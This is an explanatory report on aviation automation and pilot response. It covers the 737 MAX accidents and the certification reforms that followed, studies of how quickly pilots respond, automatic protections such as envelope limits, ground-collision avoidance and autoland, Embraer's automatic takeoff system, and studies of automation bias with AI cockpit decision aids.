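After the first nose-down movements, the Lion Air accident crew extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement but did not switch off the electric trim. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise "continuous" nose-down movements as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they had a procedure for. But these movements stopped when the pilots trimmed, then started again five seconds later.

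The previous flight shows that a crew could survive the failure, but not that most crews would. Its crew countered several trim movements before noticing the pattern. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but Indonesian investigators found that he did not report the stick shaker or the runaway trim. The next crew therefore took the aircraft without knowing how serious the problem had been.

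On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure for this kind of fault. It told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew switched it off, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, they made two brief nose-up inputs with the electric trim, which means it was on again. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose once more.

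The NTSB concluded that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. US and French investigators later criticised the final Ethiopian report for paying too little attention to the crew's performance. That criticism concerns only one crew and does not justify Boeing's assumption, because the two Lion Air crews did not respond as assumed either, and a safety assessment has to cover the crews who will actually fly the aircraft.

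### Seven recommendations and their follow-up

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019. In the covering letter, it grouped the problems they addressed under three headings (NTSB, 2019).

| Problem | Recommendations to the FAA |
|---|---|
| Assessments ignored the effect of several alerts at once | Have Boeing reassess the MAX with all the alerts a fault may cause, and improve its design, procedures or training where needed. Require the same for other US-certified airliners. Tell foreign regulators about the issue |
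| Manufacturers had no standard way to validate assumptions about pilots | Develop methods to do so. Then write them into the rules and guidance, and re-examine the existing assumptions |
| Crews could not easily tell which action was most urgent | Develop design standards for tools that help diagnose failures. Then require such tools on airliners |

In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate that manufacturers were still using the same certification process. Indonesia's final accident report repeated all seven of the NTSB's recommendations. The NTSB cited a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that had already found no method for estimating how likely crews were to make mistakes with a particular design.

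Congress addressed pilot response time in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, the FAA may not certify a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. Manufacturers must support these assumptions with tests, analysis or other validation, and take account of the scientific consensus. But the ban takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations under another part of the Act, which also ordered an expert review of existing assumptions, including how pilots respond when a failure triggers several conflicting alerts.

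A requirement to validate assumptions is hard to apply without a method. In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed a dozen reports and other documents on the MAX and certification. It found no guidance on how to validate a hazard assessment's assumptions about crews. GAMA proposed that the industry develop a method that uses representative pilots and tests each system both alone and with the rest of the cockpit. Testing the systems together would have exposed the MAX pilots to the missing alerts. GAMA represents manufacturers and in some areas preferred industry methods to new regulation, but the NTSB found the same lack of guidance.

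In December 2022 the FAA also proposed more consistent criteria for safety assessments, which it adopted in 2024. In January 2024, its *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposed requiring manufacturers to give the agency certain safety-critical information about an airliner and keep it up to date. Earlier disclosure could help the agency question an assumption, but it would not show how quickly pilots respond.

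Since 27 December 2022, U.S. law has required new airliner designs to have an alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. The requirement exempts designs whose manufacturers applied for certification before 27 December 2020, including the MAX 10. In exchange, Congress required safety improvements across the MAX fleet, with deadlines that would run from the MAX 10's certification.

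The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Boeing developed a calculated angle-of-attack value to check the two sensors, and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker or overspeed warning. These improvements directly address the distractions that Boeing left out of its simulator tests. From 20 October 2027, a newly built MAX will need them to receive its airworthiness certificate, and from 20 October 2029 airlines may not operate a MAX without them. The deadlines apply to US-registered aircraft, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026).

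### What researchers have measured

In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, written for the FAA, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) reviewed the evidence on how long pilots take to respond. They found few published figures, partly because manufacturers treat their own measurements as proprietary. The response times they did find vary widely with the task.

| Situation | Time to respond | Basis |
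|---|---|---|
| Alert that needs immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds | Simulator studies from the early 1980s |
| Collision-avoidance instruction to climb or descend | 1 to 7 seconds | Early simulator study |
| Unexpected level-off by the automation | 18 seconds on average | The 7 of 16 pilots who responded correctly |
| Loss of thrust after a bird strike | 35 seconds | Assumption by accident investigators |

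The alert studies divide the total into two or three seconds to detect the message, five or six to decide what to do and one or two to begin doing it. That leaves six to eight seconds after detection, compared with three seconds or one second in the autopilot guidance. The shorter delays may sometimes be right, because pilots can respond quickly when an instruction is simple and they expect it. In a later collision-avoidance study, pilots typically responded in under two seconds, but they had 40 seconds' notice of the other aircraft and received several instructions in the same session. They took longer when an instruction to descend changed to one to climb.

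In the level-off study, a controller told pilots to speed up and descend, but the automation levelled the aircraft to stop it from going too fast. Nine of the 16 pilots did not resolve the conflict correctly. When the researchers added cues pointing out the conflict, all the pilots responded appropriately and took less time. The pilots had between 15 and 700 hours of experience with automation, so airline pilots might do better. Still, an average that includes only the seven successful pilots does not measure how long the other nine would have needed.

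The 35 seconds comes from the investigation of the Airbus A320 that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009. Investigators allowed the crew that long to recognise the bird strike and the loss of thrust and decide what to do. In simulations, some pilots who immediately turned back reached an airport, but the one who tried to reach LaGuardia after a 35-second delay did not. Cardosi and colleagues point out that the investigators cited no data for the figure. But leaving out the delay would have made a return to the airport look much easier than it was.

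Test results also depend on which pilots take part. Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed. Cardosi and colleagues conclude that test pilots are not the best predictors of how airline pilots will behave, and advise treating simulator results as a best case. They also found too little evidence to judge manufacturers' assumptions directly. When they wrote in 2024, the FAA was still collecting data on pilot performance.

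### A worked assessment

Suppose an airliner descends to 5,000 feet and the autopilot levels it off, but the autothrottle leaves the engines at idle and gives no alert. Wiener and Curry's newsletter reports included a similar case. The figures below are illustrative, and a real assessment would take them from the aircraft's performance data and tests.

The aircraft is flying at 210 knots with its flaps retracted and stalls at 150. At idle thrust in level flight, it loses 1.25 knots a second:

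time available = (210 − 150) ÷ 1.25 = 48 seconds

The assessor allows eight seconds for the engines to accelerate, so the intervention window closes after 40 seconds, at 160 knots. A crew could act later and recover by lowering the nose, but the aircraft would lose height, which the assessor wants to avoid. If nobody acts, the aircraft stalls at low altitude, so the assessor starts by treating the failure as potentially catastrophic.

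An assessment that uses a single value might assume the pilot recognises the problem when the speed is 20 knots low, 16 seconds after the fault begins. With the standard three-second delay, the correction comes at 19 seconds, with 21 seconds to spare, so the design passes.

To represent a range of crews, the assessor can replace that one value with three assumptions:

- Nobody notices until the speed is 10 knots low, which takes eight seconds.
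- After that, one of the pilots looks at the speed at random moments, on average every 10 seconds.
- Diagnosing the problem, deciding and acting takes a median of 12 seconds. This lies between the six to eight seconds after detection in the alert studies and the 18 seconds in the level-off study. The times follow a lognormal distribution in which one crew in 20 needs more than 32 seconds.

A crew with the median time at each stage would notice after about 15 seconds and act after 27, leaving a margin of 13 seconds. But if the two stages vary independently, about 23 percent of crews would act too late, because they looked at the speed late, took a long time to understand it, or were moderately slow at both.

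The assessor can then see what would help. For the alerts in the table, the median response time is 9.5 seconds from the start of the alert, which is the middle of the measured range, and the relative spread is the same.

| What draws the crew's attention | Time left in the window after an alert | Crews that act too late |
|---|---|---|
| A look at the speed every 20 seconds on average | | 44% |
| A look every 10 seconds | | 23% |
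| A look every 5 seconds | | 11% |
| An alert at 175 knots | 12 seconds | 35% |
| An alert at 185 knots | 20 seconds | 11% |
| An alert at 195 knots | 28 seconds | 4% |

With the latest alert, about a third of crews would intervene too late, yet all three alerts would pass if the assessor used a single response time of 11 seconds, the slow end of the measured range. The earliest alert is much safer, but the assessor would also have to check how often it sounded in normal flight.

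The alert figures leave out crews who notice the speed before the alert, which tends to overstate the share who respond too late. The calculation is also based on every crew eventually doing the right thing. Nine of the 16 pilots in the level-off study did not, so the share may be understated for that reason. The result also depends on the assumed spread of response times. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of the response time were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the share of late crews with an alert at 185 knots would fall from 11 to 3 percent.

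Cardosi and colleagues consider it misguided to assign error rates to crews as engineers do to components, because people vary much more with training, fatigue and circumstances. The percentages are therefore better for comparing designs than for certifying one. An assessor can still use them to tell when a design relies too heavily on the crew. Suppose the autothrottle failed in this way once in 100,000 flight hours, the most often a major failure is allowed to occur. If 4 percent of crews acted too late, the aircraft would stall about once in 2.5 million hours. Some crews would recover from the stall, but a catastrophic failure is allowed only once in a billion hours. The assessor should not reclassify the fault as major just because most pilots would catch it. The manufacturer would have to make the fault much rarer or have the equipment correct it.

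The assessor still has to test the assumptions about the crew. Airline pilots should face the fault unexpectedly, during a normal workload and with every alert it would cause. The number of crews matters too. Cardosi and colleagues report that the FAA's evaluations of training needs usually involve only two or three crews besides the agency's own pilots. If three crews out of three responded in time, the true share of late crews could still be as high as 63 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that fewer than one crew in 20 would be late, the assessor would need to test 59 crews and have all of them respond in time. Retesting the same few crews would not be enough, because the fault would surprise them only once.

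## Letting the machine act when time is too short

If too many crews would respond late even with a good alert, the designer can have the aircraft respond instead. Airliners have long done this for the quickest control tasks, such as damping a side-to-side oscillation. Newer systems respond to larger dangers, including stalls, impending collisions with the ground or another aircraft, and pilot incapacitation.

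| System | What triggers it | What it does | How a pilot can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus envelope protection | Speed, attitude, load or angle of attack reaches a limit | Keeps the aircraft within the limit, whatever the pilot commands | Only by switching off computers or data units |
| Automatic collision avoidance on airliners | The collision-avoidance equipment issues an instruction to climb or descend | The autopilot flies the manoeuvre | Disconnect the autopilot |
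| Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 fighter | The last workable escape path is about to touch the terrain | Rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g | Hold a switch on the control stick |
| Garmin Autoland | A passenger presses a button, or the equipment detects signs that the pilot cannot fly | Chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops | Press the autopilot disconnect button |

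### Holding the aircraft inside its limits

On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the sidestick sends the pilot's commands to computers. In normal operation, the computers limit manoeuvres to 2.5 g, 67 degrees of bank and 30 degrees nose-up. They also keep the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, just short of a stall. If the angle of attack gets too large, the engines go to full thrust whatever mode the autothrust is in. The crews at Amsterdam and San Francisco had no working function that added thrust in this way.

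Airbus's "hard" protection lets a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling. The "soft" protection on Boeing's 777 makes the controls heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

US certification rules were not written for either kind, so the FAA has approved many of these functions through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one design. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) set such requirements for the high-angle-of-attack protection on Embraer's ERJ 190-300, a smaller relative of the aircraft discussed below.

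The A320 that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 shows the benefit and the drawback of flight-envelope protection. The captain flew the last part of the glide slower than he intended. US investigators found that the protection let him pull fully back on the sidestick without risking a stall. It also reduced the effect of his final nose-up command, and the aircraft hit the water faster than its designers had assumed for a ditching.

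### Avoiding other aircraft and the ground

Airliners carry equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and, if two are on course to collide, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, it does so about 25 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. Suppose the instruction is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, and a gentle pull takes three seconds to build up that rate:

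height gained = 25 × (25 − delay − 1.5)

A pilot who responds in one second gains about 560 feet, while one who takes seven seconds, at the slow end of the range in the early simulator study, gains about 410 feet. In 2009 Airbus certified an autopilot on the A380 that flies the manoeuvre itself, and later offered the function on other models. The autopilot responds promptly and pulls no harder than necessary. Startled pilots sometimes pull too hard, which can injure passengers or take the plane towards a third aircraft.

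The instructions work only if both aircraft follow them. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the equipment on a Tupolev Tu-154 instructed the crew to climb, but a controller had told them to descend. They descended. The crew of an approaching Boeing 757 also descended, following the instructions from their own equipment. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. An autopilot would have followed the equipment's instructions, though either crew could still have disconnected it.

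A fighter pilot can have no usable time at all. In a tight turn, the force can drain blood from the pilot's brain and cause a loss of consciousness, and recovering enough to fly typically takes 20 to 30 seconds. Consider an F-16 diving at 600 knots, 50 degrees nose-down and 10,000 feet above the ground. It descends about 780 feet a second and needs roughly 2,800 feet to pull out at 5 g:

intervention window = (10,000 − 2,800) ÷ 780 ≈ 9 seconds

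An alert cannot help an unconscious pilot in nine seconds. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with automatic ground-collision avoidance in 2014. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up immediately, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It acts only when the predicted path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground.

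The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. Acting so late serves the second requirement, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

By the early 2020s the air force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016 a student over Arizona blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his aircraft dived until the system pulled it out while an instructor in another jet called for him to recover. Such cases are unusually good evidence because the recording shows the aircraft heading for the ground and the computer pulling it up while the pilot makes no attempt to do so. Without the system, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed.

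### Emergency autoland

Garmin Autoland, first certified in 2020 on a small Piper turboprop, deals with an emergency that may last half an hour, but if the only pilot has collapsed, no amount of time is enough for them to intervene. A passenger can start the system by pressing a guarded button, or it can start by itself, for example after a loss of cabin pressure. It then selects a runway using weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach and brakes to a stop.

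The system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, and a synthetic voice told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

According to the operator, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully alert. They left the system engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The landing showed that the equipment can bring an aircraft down safely in a real emergency, but not that it can detect incapacitation, which it had wrongly inferred from the cabin pressure. The mistake did no harm because the pilots could watch the landing and could have cancelled it with one button.

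Manufacturers are extending the system to larger aircraft. AIAA's *Embraer’s Autoland-Equipped Phenom 300EV Secures FAA, EASA, ANAC Certification* (2026) reports that Brazilian, US and European regulators had approved a business jet with Autoland by August 2026.

### Accident rates by generation

For airliners, the usual evidence for automatic protection is a comparison of accident rates. Airbus' annual analysis sorts jets into four generations. The first consists of the early jets of the 1950s and 1960s, and the second had better autopilots. The third added electronic displays and the flight management system, and the fourth added computerised flight controls with envelope protection. In recent editions, the fourth generation has the lowest rate of fatal accidents, and its rate of accidents from loss of control in flight is at least three-quarters lower than the third's.

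Boeing's annual summary counts accidents by aircraft type. The table gives approximate lifetime rates of accidents that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone on board.

| Aircraft | Entered service | Hard envelope protection | Fatal hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 1968 | No | about 0.9 |
| 737-300 to -500 | 1984 | No | about 0.25 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 1998 | No | about 0.1 |
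| A320 family | 1988 | Yes | about 0.1 |

The rate for the 737 fell about ninefold over three versions, and the last version's rate matches the A320's. None of the three had envelope protection like the A320's, so something else must explain most of that fall. Terrain warnings, more reliable engines, better training and better weather information all arrived over the same decades. New aircraft also tend to go first to airlines with money for maintenance and training, while old ones often end up with operators that have less.

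Airbus' figure for loss-of-control accidents is more informative than a total for all accidents, because envelope protection should prevent this kind in particular, while a general improvement in airlines would lower every category. But Airbus' fourth generation includes Boeing aircraft with soft protection as well as its own aircraft with hard protection, so the figure can't be used to compare the two. It also doesn't separate the effect of protection, which acts in emergencies, from that of the modes and route computers that pilots supervise all day.

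Fatal accident rates for newer aircraft types are also uncertain because the numbers are small. A type that has made 10 million flights without a fatal accident could still have a true rate as high as 0.3 per million, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is worse than the established rate for a 737-300. A recent design can also have a poor safety record, as the 737 MAX did with two fatal accidents in its first two years.

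### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. One of its three air data and inertial reference units, which measure the aircraft's motion and the air around it, began sending short spikes of false data. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received repeated, contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. About two minutes later, the aircraft pitched down sharply without a command from either pilot.

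To guard against bad data, the flight control computers compared three measurements of angle of attack. If one of those they relied on jumped, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Australian investigators found that if one spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present just as it ended, the computers accepted the second spike as valid. They then had a reading of about 50 degrees, far above the stall angle, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall.

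The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond until the false command ended, within about two seconds. It had pitched to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and lost 650 feet. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

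A function that had priority over the pilot harmed the passengers within about a second, so quick reactions could not have protected them. The crew had two minutes of warnings beforehand, but no procedure connected those warnings with the flight controls or specified which unit to switch off.

The investigators knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That rate is within the limit for a hazardous failure, which is one in 10 million hours, though a single event is weak evidence of the true rate. Airbus changed the method the computers used. The investigators never established why the unit started producing spikes.

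A November 2014 case developed more slowly. Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in position as it climbed out of Bilbao, Spain. Their readings matched, so the computers disregarded the third sensor, which was correct. Duplicate sensors help only if they fail independently, and ice can stop two at once. Near 31,000 feet the stall protection lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent by holding the stick back. They later disabled the protection by switching off a data unit. Airbus and European regulators then gave all crews a procedure for doing this.

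Hard protection prevents a pilot who has made a mistake from stalling the aircraft, while soft protection makes it easier for the pilot to overrule the computer when it is wrong. Which is safer depends on how often the pilot and the computer are each wrong when they disagree, and accidents are now too rare for accident counts to settle that.

### Embraer's automatic takeoff

Envelope protection and the other systems above activate when something has gone wrong, but Embraer, the Brazilian manufacturer, has automated takeoff, a normal manoeuvre that leaves little time to correct a mistake. On 30 November 2026 it announced that Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, had certified an automatic takeoff system for the E195-E2, a regional jet with up to about 140 seats. Charpentreau (2026), in *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff*, describes it as a first for an airliner. Embraer now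 calls it the Embraer Auto Takeoff System, but most earlier documents call it E2TS.

The crew select the function on a cockpit display after lining up on the runway, and it engages when they push the thrust levers to the takeoff position. The pilots steer along the centreline with the pedals, helped by some automatic rudder input. At rotation speed, when a pilot would normally pull back on the controls, the system raises the nose. It then controls pitch, bank and direction in the initial climb. The ordinary autopilot takes over at 200 feet, according to CNN.

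The pilots keep their hands on the controls but must not pull back. "If you try to rotate it, the system will disengage," Luis Carlos Affonso, a senior Embraer engineer, told FlightGlobal.

Most of the benefit comes from consistency. Takeoff distance runs from the start of the roll until the aircraft is 35 feet up. Raising the nose higher gets the aircraft into the air sooner, but raising it too high on the ground makes the tail strike the runway. Pilots vary in how far they raise the nose, so they normally stay well short of that angle. The automatic system is more consistent, so it can go closer to the angle, then raise the nose further as soon as the wheels leave the ground.

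An aircraft that needs less runway can carry more passengers or fuel from a short one. Aviation Week's *Embraer Introduces Automatic Takeoffs For E2 Family* reported in 2024 that Embraer expected its automatic takeoff system to add 350 nautical miles of range from London City Airport, enough to reach Istanbul, and up to 500 from some other airports. *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* (Ryan, 2026) notes that Avelo Airlines, a US carrier, gave the system as one reason for ordering 50 E2 jets. LATAM, based in Chile, is due to be the first operator, according to *Brazil Certifies Embraer’s Auto Takeoff System for E195-E2* (Daleo, 2026).

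### What the FAA proposed

Takeoff rules allow for differences in how pilots raise the nose. In October 2026 the FAA proposed special conditions that allow instead for sensor errors and tolerances in the automatic system. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, sets out the main requirements:

- After an engine failure, the takeoff distance must not exceed the figure in the flight manual, even with the largest expected error in rotation speed.
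- With both engines working, such errors must not add more than 1 percent to the takeoff distance.
- The system must not produce unsafe flight characteristics, including when the aircraft is out of trim.

ANAC had adopted a similar condition in September, according to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*.

If the published distance is 4,500 feet, the 1 percent limit is 45 feet, which an aircraft moving at 140 knots covers in about a fifth of a second. No pilot could notice that the nose had stayed down and pull back on the controls in that time, so the limit applies only to how precisely the system performs when it is working normally.

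With both engines working, US rules add 15 percent to the takeoff distance measured in tests. For a published distance of 4,500 feet, this margin is nearly 590 feet, or about 2.5 seconds at 140 knots. The rules add no such margin for takeoffs with an engine failure, so a pilot who takes over late in that case uses up runway or clearance over obstacles.

### The pilots' objection and Embraer's case

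The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents airline pilots in the US and Canada, opposed the FAA's proposal in a letter of 27 November. In *Pilots’ Union Opposes Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, Ryan (2026) quotes Christopher Sidor, who chairs ALPA's aircraft design group, as saying the system removes the pilot from active control, "converting the pilot into a monitor of an automated maneuver" just when the aircraft may need rapid, skilled handling.

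The pilots' union ALPA wants pilots to be able to override Embraer's automatic takeoff system immediately and to get both visible and audible alerts if it malfunctions. It also questions how the system would handle an engine failure or wind shear (a sudden change in wind), and doubts that the system is needed. According to Haße (2026), in *US-Piloten fordern gründliche Prüfung von Embraer-Auto-Take-Off*, the union wants the FAA and Embraer to examine accidents, incidents and errors in takeoff technique to show that a safety problem exists and that automation would measurably reduce it.

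Patrice London, an Embraer engineer, told CNN that "the system is better than the pilots" at this manoeuvre because a thousand of its takeoffs would all be the same. Embraer developed the control method in thousands of simulated takeoffs. It says the system copes with crosswinds and engine failures, and reduces the crew's workload most when an engine fails, which is when they are busiest.

The system uses three flight control computers and four air data sensors. FlightGlobal reports that it is designed to disengage after a single failure without a significant deviation and return control to the pilot, whose hands are already in place. CNN adds that an alarm sounds. Embraer compares the function to automatic landing, which airlines have used since the 1960s, and says it is not a step towards removing a pilot.

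A rough calculation supports Embraer's position on random equipment failures. With both engines working, the aircraft takes roughly ten seconds to climb from rotation to 200 feet. If the system failed at random once in 100,000 hours, it would fail in those ten seconds on about one takeoff in 36 million. Even after an engine failure, when the climb might take more than half a minute, the exposure is short. The estimate understates the risk if a fault stays hidden until the system first tries to raise the nose, or if the conditions that make a takeoff difficult also disturb the sensors.

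ALPA's argument is stronger when the system works as designed but has been given a wrong input. Airways Magazine notes that rotation speed is both the speed at which the system raises the nose and the speed pilots use to check that it has done so. If the crew entered too low a weight, the system would raise the nose at too low a speed and the check would show nothing wrong, much as comparing the altimeters showed nothing wrong at Paris. A pilot rotating by hand might feel the aircraft respond sluggishly and hold off or add thrust. But some pilots in that position have struck the tail, which a system that controls the pitch angle precisely might avoid.

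An aircraft that uses the full performance gain takes off heavier than a hand-flown takeoff from the same runway would allow. If the system disengages at rotation speed, it is too late to stop, and the pilot has to rotate by hand at a weight calculated for automatic rotation. ALPA has asked that Embraer show compliance with the takeoff requirements in both manual and automatic operation. If the FAA required this at the higher weight, much of the performance gain might disappear. The FAA could instead require Embraer to show only that a pilot who takes over unexpectedly still clears obstacles safely, even if the takeoff distance is longer than with the automatic system.

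Embraer told FlightGlobal that pilots would attend a half-day ground class, and told Aviation Week in 2024 that they would probably need no extra simulator sessions. That may be enough to teach pilots to leave the controls alone, but it seems less likely to prepare them to take over within a second or two. Pilots in Landman's and Casner's experiments did worse when familiar problems came as a surprise, and a class cannot reproduce that surprise.

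ALPA wants proof of a safety problem, which certification does not normally require. A manufacturer may introduce equipment for commercial reasons if it meets the safety standard. But Embraer claims that the system improves safety, and ALPA is right that the public case consists mostly of the company's own statements. The FAA's comment period closed on 27 November. Brazil has approved the system, but that approval does not permit US airlines to use it.

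### Choosing between action, an alert and human control

Automatic action is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. For a given danger, that means:

*e* × (*q* − *m*) > *f* × *s*

Here *e* is how often the danger arises, *q* is the share of crews who would respond too late, and *m* is the share of cases in which the automatic system would fail to prevent the harm. The term *f* is how often the system acts when it should not, and *s* is the share of those false actions that end equally badly.

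The autothrottle fault in the worked assessment occurs once in 100,000 hours, and 4 percent of crews catch it too late even with the earliest alert. An automatic correction that missed one case in 1,000 would prevent one stall in about 2.6 million hours. If it also acted falsely once in 10 million hours, and one false action in ten caused a stall, it would cause one stall in 100 million hours. With these figures, the automatic correction is clearly better than the alert alone. But if a better alert reduced the share of late crews to one in 1,000, the automatic correction would prevent no additional stalls and would still cause some by acting falsely.

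Designers seldom know these numbers well, but rough values can be enough. For an unconscious fighter pilot, *q* is close to 1, so even an imperfect system saves lives. For an ordinary takeoff, *q* is very small because pilots rarely fail to raise the nose, so most of the benefit has to come from performance.

The system also needs one response that is right almost every time, such as pulling up when a fighter is about to hit the ground. Turning back after an engine failure is sometimes right and sometimes fatal, so the system should instead alert or advise the crew, provided they have time to respond. If the problem lasts for many minutes and depends on weather, passengers and other aircraft, the crew should normally keep control, with automation holding the flight path while they think. The exception is when nobody is able to keep control, which is what autoland is for.

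False actions are easier to accept when the design limits their force and duration. An autopilot that climbs gently to avoid an aircraft that isn't there causes little trouble, but a computer that can push the nose down hard should require much stronger evidence before doing so. Pilots must also be able to override a false action before it does harm. The King Air's disconnect button easily allowed this, but on the Qantas flight, switching off a data unit would have taken longer than the pitch-down.

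Designers also have to consider the state of the aircraft when the system returns control. A pilot who takes over in level flight at 200 feet with speed to spare has a manageable task, but one who takes over at rotation speed, at a weight chosen for automatic takeoff, may not. Regulators could test the more difficult case by giving airline crews an unannounced disengagement at the heaviest permitted weight, sometimes with an engine failure, and measuring how much runway and obstacle clearance remain.

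## AI decision aids and smaller crews

When a problem lasts many minutes and has no single right answer, the crew normally keeps control, and designers can help by giving the pilots better advice. A flight management system (FMS) already calculates how long it would take to reach an airport and how much fuel would be left. The pilots have to interpret those figures and decide whether the runway is long enough after a hydraulic failure, or whether a sick passenger can wait for a better hospital. An AI decision aid does some of this interpretation by combining the aircraft's condition with weather reports, runway data and manuals, then suggesting a cause or ranking the options.

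Pilots using a decision aid have to supervise its judgement as well as the flight path, and the judgement is harder to check. The displays show how far the aircraft has strayed from its path, but to find out whether the aid has ranked airports wrongly, the pilots have to redo some of the reasoning.

Few products in service go this far. Garmin's Smart Glide, introduced in 2021 for single-engine aircraft that lose power, picks an airport within gliding distance and steers towards it, but it uses conventional software. Machine learning is closer to approval for detecting things than for giving advice. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, the head of the European regulator's AI programme expected that in early 2026 the regulator might certify an AI system for spotting other aircraft.

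Aids that advise airline crews are mostly prototypes. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes one, FOR-DEC AI, which organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty. Its name comes from a decision-making routine that many airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Assistants that would carry out emergency procedures or stand in for a second pilot are still proposals, which researchers test in simulators.

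### When pilots follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied how pilots respond when a normally reliable indication is false. Twenty-five airline pilots each flew a NASA simulator alone. During a go-around, the alerting display showed a false engine fire message, while the engine's readings were normal and the other fire warnings stayed off. All 21 pilots who encountered this event shut the engine down. Yet pilots in the study also said that such a message was not enough to establish a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine at idle until they had finished the go-around.

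The pilots had some reason to act quickly, because fire messages are usually true. But about two-thirds of the pilots later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. A pilot who believes another sign has already confirmed the fire message has no reason to look for one.

In a follow-up study published in 2001, Mosier and colleagues found that two-pilot crews made errors from automation bias about as often as pilots flying alone. Training about the bias and prompts to verify the information made no measurable difference.

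Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a more complicated kind of advice: where to land when a flight cannot reach its destination. Thirty-two pilots from four German airlines flew three scenarios in an A320 simulator, with the aid on a tablet beside them. Eight pilots used each version of the aid:

- One recommended up to three airports once an emergency began.
- One gave no recommendations but continuously marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, starting in normal flight.
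- One combined this continuous support with recommendations.
- One showed the same table of airports without any AI advice.

The aid ranked airports with a formula that its developers had tuned by hand:

score = *w*₁ × *s*₁ + *w*₂ × *s*₂ + …

Each *s* measures how well an airport meets a criterion, such as fuel remaining or crosswind, and each *w* is the weight of that criterion. A factor the developers left out has, in effect, a weight of zero, and the ranking does not show that it is missing.

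In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the aircraft was due to land there. The aid recommended Hanover, which is nearby and had good weather. But the aid's formula did not include traffic, and other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover anyway, and how quickly pilots using each version of the aid decided in a different scenario, an engine failure after leaving Geneva.

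| Version of the aid | Chose Hanover | Average decision time after the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds faster than with no AI advice |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds faster |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds faster |

The recommendations clearly made the poor choice more common than it was without AI. The evidence that continuous support is safer is much weaker. Even if the two versions were equally good, a gap of six to three or larger between groups of eight would arise by chance about one time in six. Continuous support also misled some pilots by marking slightly wet runways in red, which they found hard to ignore even when they considered the wetness harmless.

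The third scenario helps explain when advice saves time. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe, and nearly every pilot chose Casablanca, the closest option. Pilots who saw only recommendations were no faster than those with no AI advice. Those with both kinds of support decided about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many of them had already picked Casablanca during normal flight in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while the others had to check it from scratch.

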